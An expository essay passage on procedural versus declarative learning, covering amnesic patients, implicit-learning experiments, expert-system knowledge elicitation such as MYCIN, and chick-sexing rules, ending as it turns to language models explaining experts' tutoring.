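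These objections apply more to healthy people than to patients. As Kalra notes, if amnesic patients can do a task and people with basal ganglia disease cannot, then procedural learning can be enough to do it. But a healthy person may do the same task in another way, or with both kinds of learning at once. Losing one kind could also make the other work worse, if the two normally cooperate, or better, if one normally suppresses the other.

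Kalra recommends measuring both contributions instead of looking for a task that isolates one. Researchers could compare a condition in which declarative and procedural learning favour the same response with one in which they favour opposite responses. If declarative learning contributes *A* and procedural learning contributes *B*, the first condition measures *A* + *B* and the second measures *A* − *B*. Half the sum of the results gives *A*, and half the difference gives *B*. This assumes that the contributions add or subtract, so the method could mislead if one kind of learning changes the other when they conflict.

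### E.P.'s slow habits

Another patient, E.P., had extensive damage mostly confined to the medial temporal lobe. In *Robust habit learning in the absence of awareness*, Bayley, Frascino and Squire (2005) taught him and a second patient to choose the correct object in each of eight pairs. A healthy person can memorize which objects are correct. The two patients needed many weeks to learn them, and at the start of each session they could not describe the task, the instructions or the objects.

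In the 1990s, H.M. and another amnesic patient learned little or nothing on a similar task, and the researchers who tested them concluded that people cannot learn it by habit. E.P.'s success suggests that they can, but that it takes a great deal of repetition. What he learned was also rigid. His performance collapsed when Bayley and colleagues changed the format of the task, whereas the mirror tracers had coped well with a new pattern. Learning without memory of the training can therefore produce a general skill or a narrow habit, and findings about one may not apply to the other.

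In *Medial Temporal Lobe Amnesia*, Bayley and Squire (2002) report that E.P. even gradually learned some facts this way, and they attribute this to non-declarative memory. H.M. could draw an accurate floor plan of a house he had moved into five years after his operation. He may have formed a weak declarative memory of it, because he had walked through its rooms thousands of times and some of the brain tissue around his hippocampus had survived. What amnesic patients can learn depends partly on how much repetition they get and which tissue they have lost, so the rule that they learn skills but not facts is too simple.

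### Did H.M. learn a skill?

Stanley and Krakauer, who think that skill depends partly on knowledge of facts, argue that researchers have drawn the wrong lesson from H.M. They point out that he received verbal instructions each time he did the mirror task, so he could use them during the task even though he later forgot them. Amnesic patients in later experiments depended on instructions too. Shumita Roy and Norman Park, for example, gave patients unfamiliar tools whose use nobody could work out by looking. The patients handled the tools better from day to day, but only when the researchers explained every day what each tool was for and how to use it. Someone who needs such instructions before every use would hardly count as skilled.

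According to Stanley and Krakauer, amnesic patients gain only one part of skill, "motor acuity". Their movements become smoother and less variable, much as a person's eye for the angle of a line gets sharper with practice. A healthy person practising the same task might also notice that a certain posture works better and adopt it the next day, which a patient who has forgotten the discovery cannot do.

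This limits what H.M.'s case can show about skill, but the instructions do not explain his improvement. He received them on both the first and third days and did better on the third, so he had retained something he could not recall. "Motor acuity" is also too narrow a term for what other patients learned, because smoother movements would not help anyone square 43 or read a word backwards. Stanley and Krakauer are more convincing when they say that these patients could not have organized the activity for themselves from one day to the next.

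Two published replies accepted much of their argument. Toner (2014), in *Knowledge of facts mediate "continuous improvement" in elite sport*, adds examples from sport. Elite golfers work out before a shot how the wind will affect the ball, and Padraig Harrington, who has won three major championships, tried to improve his technique throughout his career. These examples are good evidence that experts use facts, but weaker evidence that they needed them to become skilled, because nobody can remove an expert's knowledge of the facts and test what skill remains.

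van Dijk and Bongers (2013), in *Knowledge and skill*, welcome the new reading of H.M. but reject the theory behind it. They complain that Stanley and Krakauer treat knowledge as a hidden state that comes first and then guides movement. They prefer to see knowledge and skill as two aspects of what a person does in a particular situation, with neither underlying the other. They do not say what H.M. would have done differently if they were right, so his improvement at mirror drawing cannot settle this part of the dispute.

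### L.S.J., who could still explain how to fly

Lonni Sue Johnson, whom researchers call L.S.J., drew six covers for *The New Yorker*, played the viola, and had flown a plane more than 400 times. In 2007, a viral infection destroyed her hippocampus. She remembers almost nothing of her past, including her wedding day. She has also lost most of her general knowledge, even about art and music, and can no longer name any famous composers.

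Neuroscience News' *How a Woman With Amnesia Defies Conventional Wisdom About Memory* describes how Emma Gregory and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University tested what L.S.J., a woman with amnesia, still knew about art, music, flying and driving. They asked her about 80 questions on each, such as how to remove excess paint from a watercolour and how to touch a string to produce a harmonic. They asked the same questions of people of similar age and experience, and of novices. L.S.J. scored almost as high as the experienced group on art and driving. She did less well on music and flying, but still knew far more than the novices. For example, she could list the steps that keep a plane from stalling.

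She gave these answers in words, so they show declarative knowledge that she kept despite losing so much of the rest. Gregory and colleagues therefore argue that the line between declarative and other memory is less sharp than psychologists have assumed. They think her case supports Stanley and Krakauer, because the facts she kept were the ones she needed for her skills.

Alternatively, she may have used those facts more often. A pilot has to think about stalling on every flight, but a violist can play for years without listing composers. Comparing facts about her skills with other facts she had used equally often would help test this. L.S.J. learned to paint and fly before her illness, so her answers are evidence about which old knowledge amnesia spares. H.M.'s drawing sessions tested what a patient can still learn.

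L.S.J. had not painted in watercolour, flown or driven since her illness. The questions tested whether she could describe these activities, and a person can lose the ability to do something and still be able to describe it.

### Describing an action without being able to perform it

This happens in some people with apraxia. Apraxia is a disorder of purposeful movement that weakness or a failure to understand the request cannot explain, and it often follows a stroke in the left half of the brain. A doctor might ask a patient to mime using a toothbrush. The patient may be able to say what a toothbrush is for and how to use one, but then hold the imaginary brush the wrong way round or move it in the wrong direction. The patient has brushed their teeth thousands of times, so lack of practice does not explain the failed execution.

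The same patient may brush their teeth quite well at the bathroom sink that evening. People with apraxia often do better with a real tool in its usual setting than when they mime an action on request. So the patient may not have lost the skill altogether, and a clinic test can overstate the problem.

The gap between describing and doing is clear only in apraxia patients whose language and knowledge of tools have survived. Damage to the left half of the brain often affects language too, which makes it hard to find out what a patient could describe if their language were intact. Some patients also no longer know what tools are for.

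Apraxia and H.M.'s amnesia do not together form a double dissociation because they involve different kinds of declarative knowledge. H.M. could not remember practice sessions, whereas a patient with apraxia can describe a procedure. A person can have either kind of knowledge without the other. The mirror-reading study made a better comparison because both groups took the same two tests.

### Forgetting the training and misreporting the method

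The amnesic patients lack memory of the training. Researchers mostly asked them about the past, such as whether they had seen the star before or which words had been on the cards, rather than about how they were doing the task. A patient tracing in a mirror might correctly say, "I have to move it the opposite way from how it looks", and forget both the remark and the task within minutes.

Showing that H.M. misreported his method would have required asking him how he kept the pencil between the lines and comparing his answer with his movements. The man who learned to square numbers was asked about his method, but Oudman and colleagues say only that he could not state the algorithm. They do not say that he described a different one.

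## Can healthy people learn rules they cannot state?

An amnesic patient who cannot say how he does a task may have known earlier and forgotten. Healthy people remember their training, so if they get better at something but cannot say what they learned, forgetting is a much less likely reason. The psychologist Arthur Reber coined the term "implicit learning" for this kind of learning in 1967. Psychologists still disagree about whether these learners are unaware of what they have learned or whether researchers have asked them the wrong questions.

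### Three tasks

Reber used an artificial grammar, which is a small network of points joined by one-way paths. Each path has a letter, and any route from the start to an exit spells a legal string. In an example from Perruchet's *Implicit Learning* (2008), MTTV and VXVRXVT are legal but MXVT is not. Reber had people memorize legal strings without mentioning any rules. He then told them that the strings followed rules and had them sort 44 new strings into legal and illegal ones. According to Shanks and St. John's *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems* (1994), they got 79% right, well above chance, but could not state the rules.

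In 1987, Nissen and Bullemer introduced the serial reaction time task, the key-pressing task with a hidden sequence that Korsakoff patients learned. *Exercise Reduces Competition between Procedural and Declarative Memory Systems* (Chen, Roig and Wright, 2020) used a version in which four positions lit up in the repeating order 2–3–1–4–3–2–4–1–3–4–2–1. People get faster, but they might just be getting used to the keys. Researchers therefore switch to a random order, and if people slow down, they must have learned something about the pattern. Nissen and Bullemer's participants did slow down. Yet Frensch and Miner (1994) report that when asked to recall the pattern or predict the next position, the participants gave answers suggesting that they had not necessarily been aware of it.

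In the third task, people run a simulated sugar factory. On each turn they choose how many workers to employ, see how much sugar the factory makes, and try to keep output at 9,000 tons. If *W* is the workforce in hundreds and *P* is the output in thousands of tons, then

*P*ₜ = 2*W*ₜ − *P*ₜ₋₁

where the program raises any result below 1 to 1 and cuts any result above 12 to 12. The minus sign makes the factory behave oddly. Suppose it has just made 5,000 tons. A workforce of 900 would hold output steady at 9,000 tons if it were already there, but from 5,000 it gives 2 × 9 − 5 = 13, which the program cuts to 12. If the person keeps the same 900 workers, output falls to 6,000, returns to 12,000, and goes on alternating. The right move is to employ 700 workers for one turn and then 900. On about two thirds of turns, the program also shifts output up or down by 1,000 tons, which makes the equation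 harder to spot.

Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, found that practice made people better at controlling systems like this one but no better at answering written questions about them. People who received a detailed explanation of the system between two sets of trials answered more questions correctly than people who received none, but they kept the system on target no more often.

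A single kind of knowledge could still produce this apparent double dissociation, because the instructed group did no worse at control. This could happen if control improves early and then levels off, while answers improve only later. Berry and Broadbent also found that people who were better at controlling the system tended to be worse at answering questions about it, which is harder to explain with a single kind of knowledge.

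### Asking about the right knowledge

Shanks and St. John argue that an experiment must meet two criteria to show that people are unaware of what they have learned. Under the Information Criterion, researchers must ask about the knowledge that actually produces the performance. Under the Sensitivity Criterion, their test of awareness must detect all the relevant conscious knowledge, or at least as much of it as the performance measure does.

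An old experiment shows why the first condition matters. In the 1950s, researchers asked people to say whatever words came to mind and murmured "umhmm" after every plural noun. People began to say more plural nouns but could not report the connection. In 1961, Dulany showed that they were following a different rule, which was to stay in the same category after an "umhmm". Someone who had said "emeralds" would go on to "rubies", which is also plural. The participants knew what rule they were following, but the researchers had counted only the rule about plural nouns as correct.

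Something similar can happen with artificial grammars. In MXVT, the pairs XV and VT both occur in legal strings, but MX never does. A person who recognizes the familiar pairs can therefore reject MXVT without knowing anything about the network. Perruchet and Pacteau tested this in 1990 by training some people on the letter pairs alone. These people later judged whole strings about as well as people who had studied whole strings. People in the study were also good at rejecting strings that contained an illegal pair, but much worse at rejecting strings that put legal pairs in an illegal order.

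People can often report this kind of knowledge. When Reber and a colleague asked participants to justify their judgements, they gave reasons for 821 of 2,000 strings, most commonly that a particular pair of letters was or wasn't allowed. They gave no reason for the other 1,179, where they may have guessed or used knowledge they could not put into words.

Letter pairs also cannot explain everything that people learn. When researchers replace every letter with a different one, the old pairs no longer help, but people still score above chance. In one experiment, studying letter strings helped people judge sequences of musical tones built from the same grammar, though it raised the share of correct answers by only about 5%. Shanks and St. John suggest that people could do this by noticing a few simple regularities, such as "the first two symbols are never the same", and that they might be able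 to report these if asked. This is plausible but needs testing. *Cross-cultural differences in implicit learning of chunks versus symmetries* points out that grammars like Reber's are poorly suited to settling the question, because the permitted letter groups capture most of their structure.

The reaction time task has the same problem. A well-known study from 1989 used the order of positions DBCACBDCBA, in which B and C appear three times each and A and D twice each, so people could get faster just by expecting the more common positions. Shanks and colleagues compared people who practised this sequence with a control group who saw each position as often as it appears in the sequence, but in random order. Participants who reported no knowledge of the sequence did not speed up significantly more than the control group.

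Chen and colleagues' sequence avoids this. In each cycle, every position appears three times and every possible move from one position to another occurs once, so knowing only the current position doesn't help to predict the next. But the sequence still has a simple regularity, because it doubles back, as in 2–1–2, only once in every 12 moves, while a random order without immediate repeats does so about a third of the time. People might slow down on the random trials partly because they are not used to doubling back. Perruchet describes an earlier experiment with a much more complicated rule in which people could have improved in this way.

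Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, offer an explanation of the sugar factory results that does not need two kinds of learning. There are 144 combinations of previous output and workforce, and the questions sample from all of them. People who control the factory well keep it near the target, so they see fewer combinations and can answer fewer questions than people who control it badly.

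Buchner and colleagues tested this on 38 students, who saw an average of about 20 different combinations in each set of 30 turns. As predicted, students who controlled the factory better saw fewer combinations, and those who saw more combinations answered more questions correctly. They expected this pattern only at a middle stage of learning, because a complete beginner would do badly on both measures and someone who had worked out the equation would do well on both. Their students also improved less with practice than Berry and Broadbent's had. The average number of turns on target rose from 7.6 to about 9.1, which was not a statistically significant increase.

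### Detecting what people know

Even if researchers ask about the right knowledge, people may fail to produce it. Someone who can't recall a name may recognize it at once. In the reaction time task, people respond at the keyboard with the lights in front of them and the previous few moves fresh in memory, but they have none of these cues when researchers later ask them to describe the pattern. In 1991, Dienes and colleagues tried a more helpful test. They showed people the beginning of a string, such as VXT, and asked which letters could come next. People revealed more knowledge this way than when they described the grammar freely, and the test was also more sensitive than the usual judgements of whole strings.

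A good test can also miss awareness if too few people take it. Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks (2015), in *Underpowered samples, false negatives, and unconscious learning*, reviewed 73 studies of a different task, contextual cuing, in which people search for a letter T among letter Ls. Some displays repeat, and people get faster at finding the T in them. Afterwards they take a test of awareness, such as picking out the displays they have seen before. Researchers usually call the learning implicit if their scores on this test do not differ significantly from chance.

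Of 181 statistical analyses of such tests, 78.5% showed no significant difference from chance. But if people had been guessing, only about 5% should have shown one, not 21.5%. For the 96 analyses that reported enough detail, Vadillo and colleagues calculated that people beat chance by an average of 0.31 standard deviations. The median sample of 16 people gives only about a 21% chance of detecting an effect of that size, and an 80% chance would usually require 84 people. Even without the significant results, the average was still above chance, at 0.16 standard deviations.

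Vadillo and colleagues' conclusion that learning in these experiments was conscious goes somewhat beyond the data. An above-chance average on the awareness test shows that some people recognized some displays, but a minority who had noticed the repetition could raise the average that far while everyone else was unaware. An obvious solution is to look only at people who scored at or below chance on the test. They still find the T faster in repeated displays, which seems to be clear evidence of unconscious learning.

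Vadillo and colleagues used a simulation to show that it isn't. They gave each simulated person a single quantity of knowledge, *s*, with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. This quantity determined both scores:

speed advantage in milliseconds = 100*s* + 30*e*₁

awareness score = 0.3*s* + *e*₂

Here *e*₁ and *e*₂ are separate random errors, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. About four in ten of the simulated people score zero or less on awareness, but they still have an average speed advantage of about 70 milliseconds, compared with 100 for the whole group. Many of them have a fair amount of knowledge but scored low because of random error on the noisier awareness test. Picking out the "unaware" participants afterwards therefore cannot prove that people have two kinds of knowledge, although the simulation does not prove that real people have only one.

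The same caution applies to the reaction time task. Chen and colleagues excluded 40 of their 112 participants for recalling more than four of the 12 positions. This probably reduced the influence of conscious knowledge, but it doesn't show that the remaining 72 had none.

### Replies from defenders of unconscious learning

Defenders of unconscious learning can reply that people may do well on an awareness test because of a gut feeling, such as when someone picks the right letter to follow VXT without knowing why it seems right. *Learning to suppress a distractor may not be unconscious* accepts that this is possible but points out that researchers who treat failure on a test as evidence of unconscious learning can't also attribute success to unconscious knowledge, because then no result could count against their view.

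Researchers can also ask people how confident they are. In a grammar experiment described in the survey *Unconscious knowledge*, people were right 65% of the time when they said they were literally guessing. This suggests that they knew something without knowing that they knew it. However, this analysis included only ten people, so the true average could plausibly be anywhere from just above 50% to nearly 80%. Some people may also say "guess" when they have a weak preference. Much of the dispute is about what researchers mean by awareness. Shanks and St. John count people as aware if they can bring the information to mind, whereas the confidence test also requires them to realize that they have it.

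Paul Reber (2013), not the Reber who invented the grammar task, traces much of the controversy to defining a kind of memory by an absence, because nobody can prove that something is absent. Researchers could instead define declarative memory as whatever depends on the medial temporal lobe memory system. This definition is precise, but he acknowledges that it does not directly reveal how the other kinds of memory work.

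The case for two separate kinds of learning would be stronger if some change affected them in opposite ways. Hayes and Broadbent seemed to find one in 1988, using a computer "person" that participants interacted with by typing. In one version, the computer's friendliness depended on the participant's latest message, and people could describe the rule accurately. In the other, it depended on the message before that, and they could not. When the rule changed, people adapted worse in the second version, but when they also had to generate random letters or digits, they adapted worse in the first. This reversal would be hard to explain with a single learning process, but Green and Shanks failed to replicate it in 1993.

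Kalra's 2025 review cites more recent studies in which telling people the repeating sequence did not improve their learning of the skill. In another study, people sorted items into two categories. Telling them the best strategy helped when they could use a simple rule about one feature, but not when they had to combine two features that are hard to weigh against each other in words. This resembles Berry and Broadbent's finding that instruction did not improve control.

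Kalra's group told people a rule for sorting items by shape but did not mention that one category had more warm colours and the other more cool ones. People responded more slowly when an item's colour pointed to the opposite category from its shape, so colour influenced them even though they already had a complete rule. This is good evidence that people pick up regularities they do not need, but slower responses alone can't show whether they had noticed the colour pattern.

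### Testing whether a learner can state it

Shanks and St. John object only to the claim that the learning was unconscious, not to the claim that people can perform better than they can explain. A researcher asking whether a learner "cannot state" a rule therefore has to decide which of these claims to test. Recognizing a letter pair may show that a learner is aware of it, even if they cannot mention it without a prompt.

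To test whether people can learn rules they cannot state, a researcher first has to find out which method the learner is using. The best way is to include cases where the possible methods give different answers, such as strings that put legal pairs in an illegal order. The researcher can then ask about the method that fits the learner's choices, in conditions close to those of the task and with enough questions to detect partial knowledge. It also helps to give the same questions to someone who has been taught the answer, because if that person fails too, the questions are at fault.

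One direct test of what learners can state is to have them teach someone else. In 1989, Mathews and colleagues interrupted people who were learning a grammar and asked them to explain to an imaginary partner how to recognize legal strings. When real partners received these instructions, their performance depended on what the learners had said, and they generally did worse than the learners, who had evidently left something out. In a task like the sugar factory, though, a partner might do badly even with perfect instructions, since Berry and Broadbent's detailed explanation did not improve control. A fair comparison would need a second partner who receives a complete and correct account of the method. If both partners do equally badly, the learner may have stated everything there was to state, and the partners may lack only practice.

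## Why do experts fail to state the rules they use?

The learners who explained a grammar to an imaginary partner left something out. Engineers met the same difficulty in the 1970s, when they began to build expert systems, programs that use a specialist's knowledge to solve problems in a narrow field. The engineers needed specialists to put that knowledge into words, and the specialists often could not.

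### A rule from MYCIN

Researchers at Stanford built MYCIN to diagnose blood infections and meningitis and to recommend drugs. It stored what it knew as if-then rules. Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, gives an example, Rule 85, which amounts to this:

- IF the culture came from the patient's blood,
- and the organism is gram-negative (a reaction to a laboratory stain),
- and the organism is shaped like a rod,
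- and the patient has weakened defences against infection,
- THEN the organism may be *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (0.6).

MYCIN reasons backwards from a possible conclusion. To test whether the organism is *Pseudomonas*, it searches for rules with that conclusion and checks their conditions. If a condition is unknown, it searches for another rule that would establish it, or prompts the doctor for the answer. The 0.6 is the specialist's confidence in the rule. If a second rule supported the same organism with a confidence of 0.4, MYCIN would combine them as 0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.76. So the specialist had to state the rule's conditions and also estimate, as a number, how strongly they supported its conclusion.

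The Stanford group built PUFF, a program that interprets breathing tests, by removing the rules about infections from MYCIN and adding 55 rules about lungs. No textbook contained those 55 rules, and they were harder to obtain than the rest of the program. Feigenbaum called acquiring such knowledge "the bottleneck problem" in building useful systems. He thought that specialists kept much of their knowledge private because they were unable, rather than unwilling, to share it.

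He also thought that someone else could patiently get it out of them by working through many specific cases. For PUFF, the engineers chose 100 patients, wrote rules with a lung specialist, ran the program and showed the specialist where it went wrong. The program's gaps and inconsistencies sometimes surprised or frustrated him. The process took less than 50 hours of his time. On 150 new patients, the program's diagnoses matched the specialist's in roughly 90 to 100% of cases, depending on the disease and on how closely the severity had to agree.

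That is a good result for a diagnostic program, but it is weaker evidence that the engineers had found the specialist's own rules, because different rules could reach the same conclusions. MYCIN did not organize or use its knowledge as human experts did when solving the same cases. It also had no rules for deciding when to take a culture, so its user had to consider meningitis before MYCIN could help.

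### Ways to question an expert

The simplest way to learn an expert's rules is to interview them. An engineer might ask a lung specialist, "How do you recognize emphysema?" The specialist will probably give the general principles they learned as a student, but is likely to leave out exceptions and anything so routine that it no longer seems worth mentioning.

Engineers can instead ask the specialist to think aloud while working on a real problem. This gets closer to what the specialist does, but it works badly when the decision is very fast. Someone who recognizes a disease at a glance may be able to report only its name.

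Cases give the specialist something definite to react to. The engineer describes a patient, asks for a diagnosis, then changes one detail and asks again. TEIRESIAS, a Stanford program, used a version of this method. When a doctor disagreed with a diagnosis from MYCIN, TEIRESIAS led him back through the reasoning until he found the faulty step, then helped him correct a rule or add one. The method doesn't uncover rules for situations that the cases don't include.

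Repertory grids come from the psychologist George Kelly's work in the 1950s. The interviewer names three things, such as asthma, chronic bronchitis and emphysema, and asks how two of them are alike and differ from the third. If the specialist answers that asthma comes in attacks while the other two persist, that contrast becomes a scale on which the specialist rates a whole list of diseases. After several rounds, the ratings may show connections that the specialist never mentioned. But a grid contains only distinctions that the specialist has words for, and it records little about what to do in what order.

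Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods that combines several of these. The interviewer goes through a task step by step, asking the expert what they notice at each point, what their options are and how they choose between them. Interviewers often repeat this with several experts and merge the results. The process is slow and still depends on what the experts can put into words.

### What experts leave out

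In 1983, Paul Johnson, who studied expert reasoning at the University of Minnesota, described a physician whom he had watched teach students and diagnose patients. The diagnostic method the physician taught did not match the one he used. When Johnson pointed this out, the physician agreed. He said that he did not know how he made diagnoses but needed something to teach, so he came up with plausible procedures and hoped the students would turn them into effective ones.

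The physician misreported his method, but the case is unusual because he knew his account was invented. An engineer who only interviewed him might have turned the invented procedure into rules. It is also a single case, and Johnson had to infer the physician's real method from watching him.

In *Problem Solving is What You Do When You Don't Know What to Do*, Kochevar and Johnson cite Johnson's article for the claim that as people become skilled, they typically lose the ability to say what they do. The physician's story doesn't establish such a loss, since he may never have been able to say how he made diagnoses. To show that practice causes this loss, researchers would have to question the same people as they learned.

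Richard Clark, David Feldon and their colleagues have tried to measure how much experts omit, and they often put it at up to 70%. In a 2012 study by Clark and others, ten trauma surgeons described how to put a temporary shunt into the main artery of the thigh. Four worked from memory, five had instruments and visual aids, and one went through a cognitive task analysis. The surgeons without aids left out nearly 70% of the necessary decision steps.

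That figure depends on what counts as a complete description. The fullest account came from the cognitive task analysis of one surgeon, which an eleventh surgeon approved, so the comparison partly shows that a long structured interview produces more detail than a short open question. A surgeon may also skip a step because it seems too obvious to mention or he does the operation slightly differently. A follow-up study could show each surgeon the full list and ask which of the missing steps he takes. A surgeon who recognizes most of them could have stated them with a better prompt, but one who denies taking a step that a video shows him taking has misreported his method.

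### Are there any rules to find?

Polanyi's account of the cyclist also explains why experts can't state their rules. A doctor attends to the patient's condition as a whole and relies on many details without attending to them, so she can't list them afterwards. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) recounts his example of the Identikit, a police set of drawn noses, mouths and hairlines. A witness who can't describe a face can use the kit to build a likeness of it. Polanyi argued that this works only because the witness can match each drawing against the remembered face, and that the witness can't explain how they do the matching.

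The same example is also encouraging for engineers, because the witness manages to communicate the face once someone supplies the right materials. Kump, Moskaliuk and colleagues (2015), in *Cognitive foundations of organizational learning*, note that Polanyi allowed that people can put some tacit knowledge into words by turning their attention to it. On this reading, whether knowledge is tacit depends largely on what the person is attending to. Kump and colleagues therefore warn against treating "tacit" as a synonym for "non-declarative", a term for how memory works. An interviewer cannot tell from an expert's silence which kind of memory the expert is using.

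The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, took a much stronger position in *Mind over Machine* (1986). They described five stages of skill, from novice to expert. A novice driver follows rules such as "change gear at this speed". With experience, drivers increasingly respond to whole situations that resemble ones they have met before. They argued that an expert normally follows no rules at all and, when asked for rules in an interview, falls back on what beginners learn. A program built from those rules will therefore perform like a competent beginner, however good the interviewer's questions are.

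Part of their evidence came from chess. They had an international master, Julio Kaplan, play at five seconds a move while adding up numbers that he heard at about one per second, and he still held his own against a slightly weaker master. This suggests that he did not need to reason consciously about each move. But he could still have been following rules, because a process can follow a rule without any conscious thought, as a pocket calculator does.

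Feigenbaum would reply that the rules exist and engineers need better ways to ask for them. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, defended a related view against Polanyi. According to Chuma and colleagues, Polanyi argued that a person needs a tacit sense of the solution even to recognize a good problem. Simon answered that it is enough to have a way of generating candidate solutions and a test for recognizing a correct one, and his own research programme guided the search with rules of thumb that people can state. Chuma and colleagues think that later systems such as AlphaGo, which learned to play Go, support only half of Simon's view, because they generate and test candidates but guide their search with learned weights that nobody can state as rules.

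Horsey (2002), in *The art of chicken sexing*, argues that experts rely on specific cues even when they feel that they see the whole at once. He compares this to reading, where most people feel that they recognize a word at a glance. When researchers asked people whether a word named a flower, they often wrongly accepted "rows", which sounds like "rose", so they must have turned the letters into sounds without noticing. Horsey also describes birdwatchers who identified birds by "jizz", the overall look of a species. None of them recognized the jizz of a distant wading bird, which turned out, when it came closer, to be a very common bird that had lost its tail.

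Horsey can be right that experts rely on cues even if nobody could write down the rule they use. If an expert weighs hundreds of cues against each other, an engineer still has nothing useful to type in. Whether a skill can be written as a rule therefore depends on how many cues it needs, which has to be determined separately for each skill.

### Sexing day-old chicks

Egg producers want only female chicks, but the visible differences between the sexes take weeks to appear. In the 1920s, Japanese researchers found that a trained person could tell the sex of a newly hatched chick from a tiny bump, called the bead, inside its vent. Professionals can sort 1,000 chicks an hour with more than 98% accuracy. Many say they often don't know how they decide. One said of a chick with no visible bead, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel."

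To find a rule, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, asked Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years, to circle the part that mattered in 18 photographs. Comparing the circled areas, they saw that the male beads were convex and the female beads were flat or concave. Carlson had known where to look, but the researchers were the ones who described the difference. When they sketched the two shapes, he agreed that it was diagnostic.

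They then wrote a one-page instruction sheet, which takes about a minute to read. It explains how to find the bead and describes male beads as round, like a ball or a watermelon, and female beads as pointed or flat. Eighteen people with no experience of chicks sorted the photographs, read the sheet and sorted them again in a different order. Another group sorted the photographs twice without reading the sheet. Five professionals with an average of 24 years' experience also took the test.

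| Group | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Novices who read the sheet | 60.5% | 84% |
| Novices who did not | 59.0% | 54.1% |
| Professionals | 72% | – |

The instructed group came from one university and the uninstructed group from another, so participants were not randomly assigned to read the sheet. But the two groups started out almost equal, and a gain of more than 23 points is hard to attribute to anything but the sheet.

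The novices also began to make the same mistakes as the professionals. Biederman and Shiffrar correlated how often the two groups got each photograph right, and the correlation rose from 0.21 before instruction to 0.82 after. This suggests that the professionals were using the shape of the bead too. It is better evidence for this than the rise in accuracy, because two different methods could be equally accurate but would probably fail on different photographs.

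The photographs were an unusual test, so the novices' higher scores don't show that a minute's reading had made them better than professionals with decades of practice. An earlier researcher had chosen the photographs to illustrate rare and difficult types. With a live chick, a professional can press the bead to see how its shape changes, which a photograph doesn't allow. In one photograph, the angle made a concave bead look convex, and all five professionals got it wrong. When Biederman and Shiffrar adjusted the scores for how common each type is, the professionals' score rose to 84.1% and the instructed novices' to 89.8%.

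The novices' accuracy of 89.8% would still be too low for a hatchery. One hatchery in the 1960s paid sexers a cent for each correct chick and charged them 35 cents for each mistake, so they had to be right more than 35 times out of 36 (about 97%) to earn anything. At 89.8%, a sexer would have lost about $27 on every thousand chicks. The professionals said they needed about two and a half months to reach 95%, and two to six years to reach their best, which averaged 99.4%. Several said they spent the later years learning rare types. One had counted 45 types for each sex, and another had heard there were more than 1,000.

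Biederman and Shiffrar also tested their rule on the same 18 photographs they had studied to find it. They knew of no other pictures, but the rule might do worse on new ones. The frequency adjustment doesn't address this, because it uses the same photographs.

The sexers already knew much of the rule, and a better question could have drawn it out. Some of them described males as "round" and females as "pointy", although none remembered seeing a simple diagram during training. Their teachers had them sort live birds and then checked the results. This counts against the Dreyfus brothers' view, because the rule came from experts and was good enough to take novices most of the way on hard pictures. But nobody has shown that a written rule can take someone from 90% to 99% accuracy. At that level, the brothers would expect experts to match a chick to a remembered type, as the sexers said they did.

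In 1940, the British air defences needed many people who could identify aircraft at a glance, but the few expert spotters had no idea how they had learned to do it or how to teach others. According to Horsey, the organizers developed their training courses partly by trial and error, and later courses for soldiers pointed out the cues that best distinguished one aircraft from another. Teachers don't always need an expert's explanation if they can find out for themselves which cues work.

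### Learning from what experts do

Engineers could apply the same idea without the interview by using rule induction, in which a program looks for rules in a collection of cases. Feigenbaum describes an early example, META-DENDRAL. A mass spectrometer breaks molecules into fragments, and chemists use rules about which bonds break to work out a molecule's structure. META-DENDRAL received results for molecules of known structure. It began with the most general rule possible, made it more specific one step at a time, and abandoned any line that the evidence did not support. Then it merged overlapping rules and removed or refined those with counterexamples. In some tests it reproduced rules that the team had previously obtained from experts. It also found rules, which specialists judged excellent, for a family of molecules that chemists had not fully worked out.

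Many later programs produce a decision tree, a series of questions that leads to an answer. They choose each question by how much it reduces uncertainty, which they often measure as entropy. If a fraction *p* of a group is male, then

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

Suppose there are nine male and nine female chicks, so *H* = 1. Eight of the males and one of the females have a convex bead. Splitting the chicks by whether the bead is convex gives two groups of nine, each with a single exception, and *H* falls to about 0.50 in both. Splitting them by weight might leave *H* near 1, so the program would test the bead first.

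The program can do this only if someone has recorded whether each bead is convex. An expert usually chooses which features to record, so the data already contain part of the expert's knowledge before the program starts learning. In chick sexing, choosing which features to record was most of the discovery.

Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky compared the two approaches in 1980, using soybean diseases. They wrote one set of rules with a plant pathologist and had a program induce another from about 300 diagnosed plants. On other plants, the pathologist's rules ranked the correct disease first about 72% of the time, and the induced rules did so nearly 98% of the time. The pathologist had presumably diagnosed plants better than his rules did, so the rules left out much of what he knew. However, the induced rules may also have included regularities that he had never used.

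Donald Michie, Claude Sammut and their colleagues took this approach to physical skills, where interviews are least helpful. They recorded three people each flying the same route 30 times in a flight simulator, from take-off to landing, and reported the results in 1992. They divided the route into seven stages, and a program learned four decision trees for each stage, one per control. Each tree predicted the pilot's action from the state of the aircraft shortly before. The trees could then fly the route and land. Michie had noticed in such work that the copy was sometimes steadier than the person, because learning averages out individual slips. He called this the clean-up effect.

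The trees should contain whatever knowledge the flights contain, but they were often large and hard to read. They also tended to fail when conditions differed from those in the recordings. A tree that has learned only when a pilot lowers the nose may not adapt to a strong wind, whereas a pilot who understands why she lowers it can. Recording behaviour lets an engineer get the skill into a machine, but it can leave a student pilot without a readable explanation of that skill.

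### Asking a language model to write the rules

Language models can turn recorded behaviour into readable advice. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026), the experts are mathematics teachers who reply to children's mistakes. In one conversation, a pupil said that Mike had ten cookies left after starting with four and eating three. A novice tutor praised the attempt and moved on, while an expert suggested drawing four cookies and erasing the three that Mike ate.

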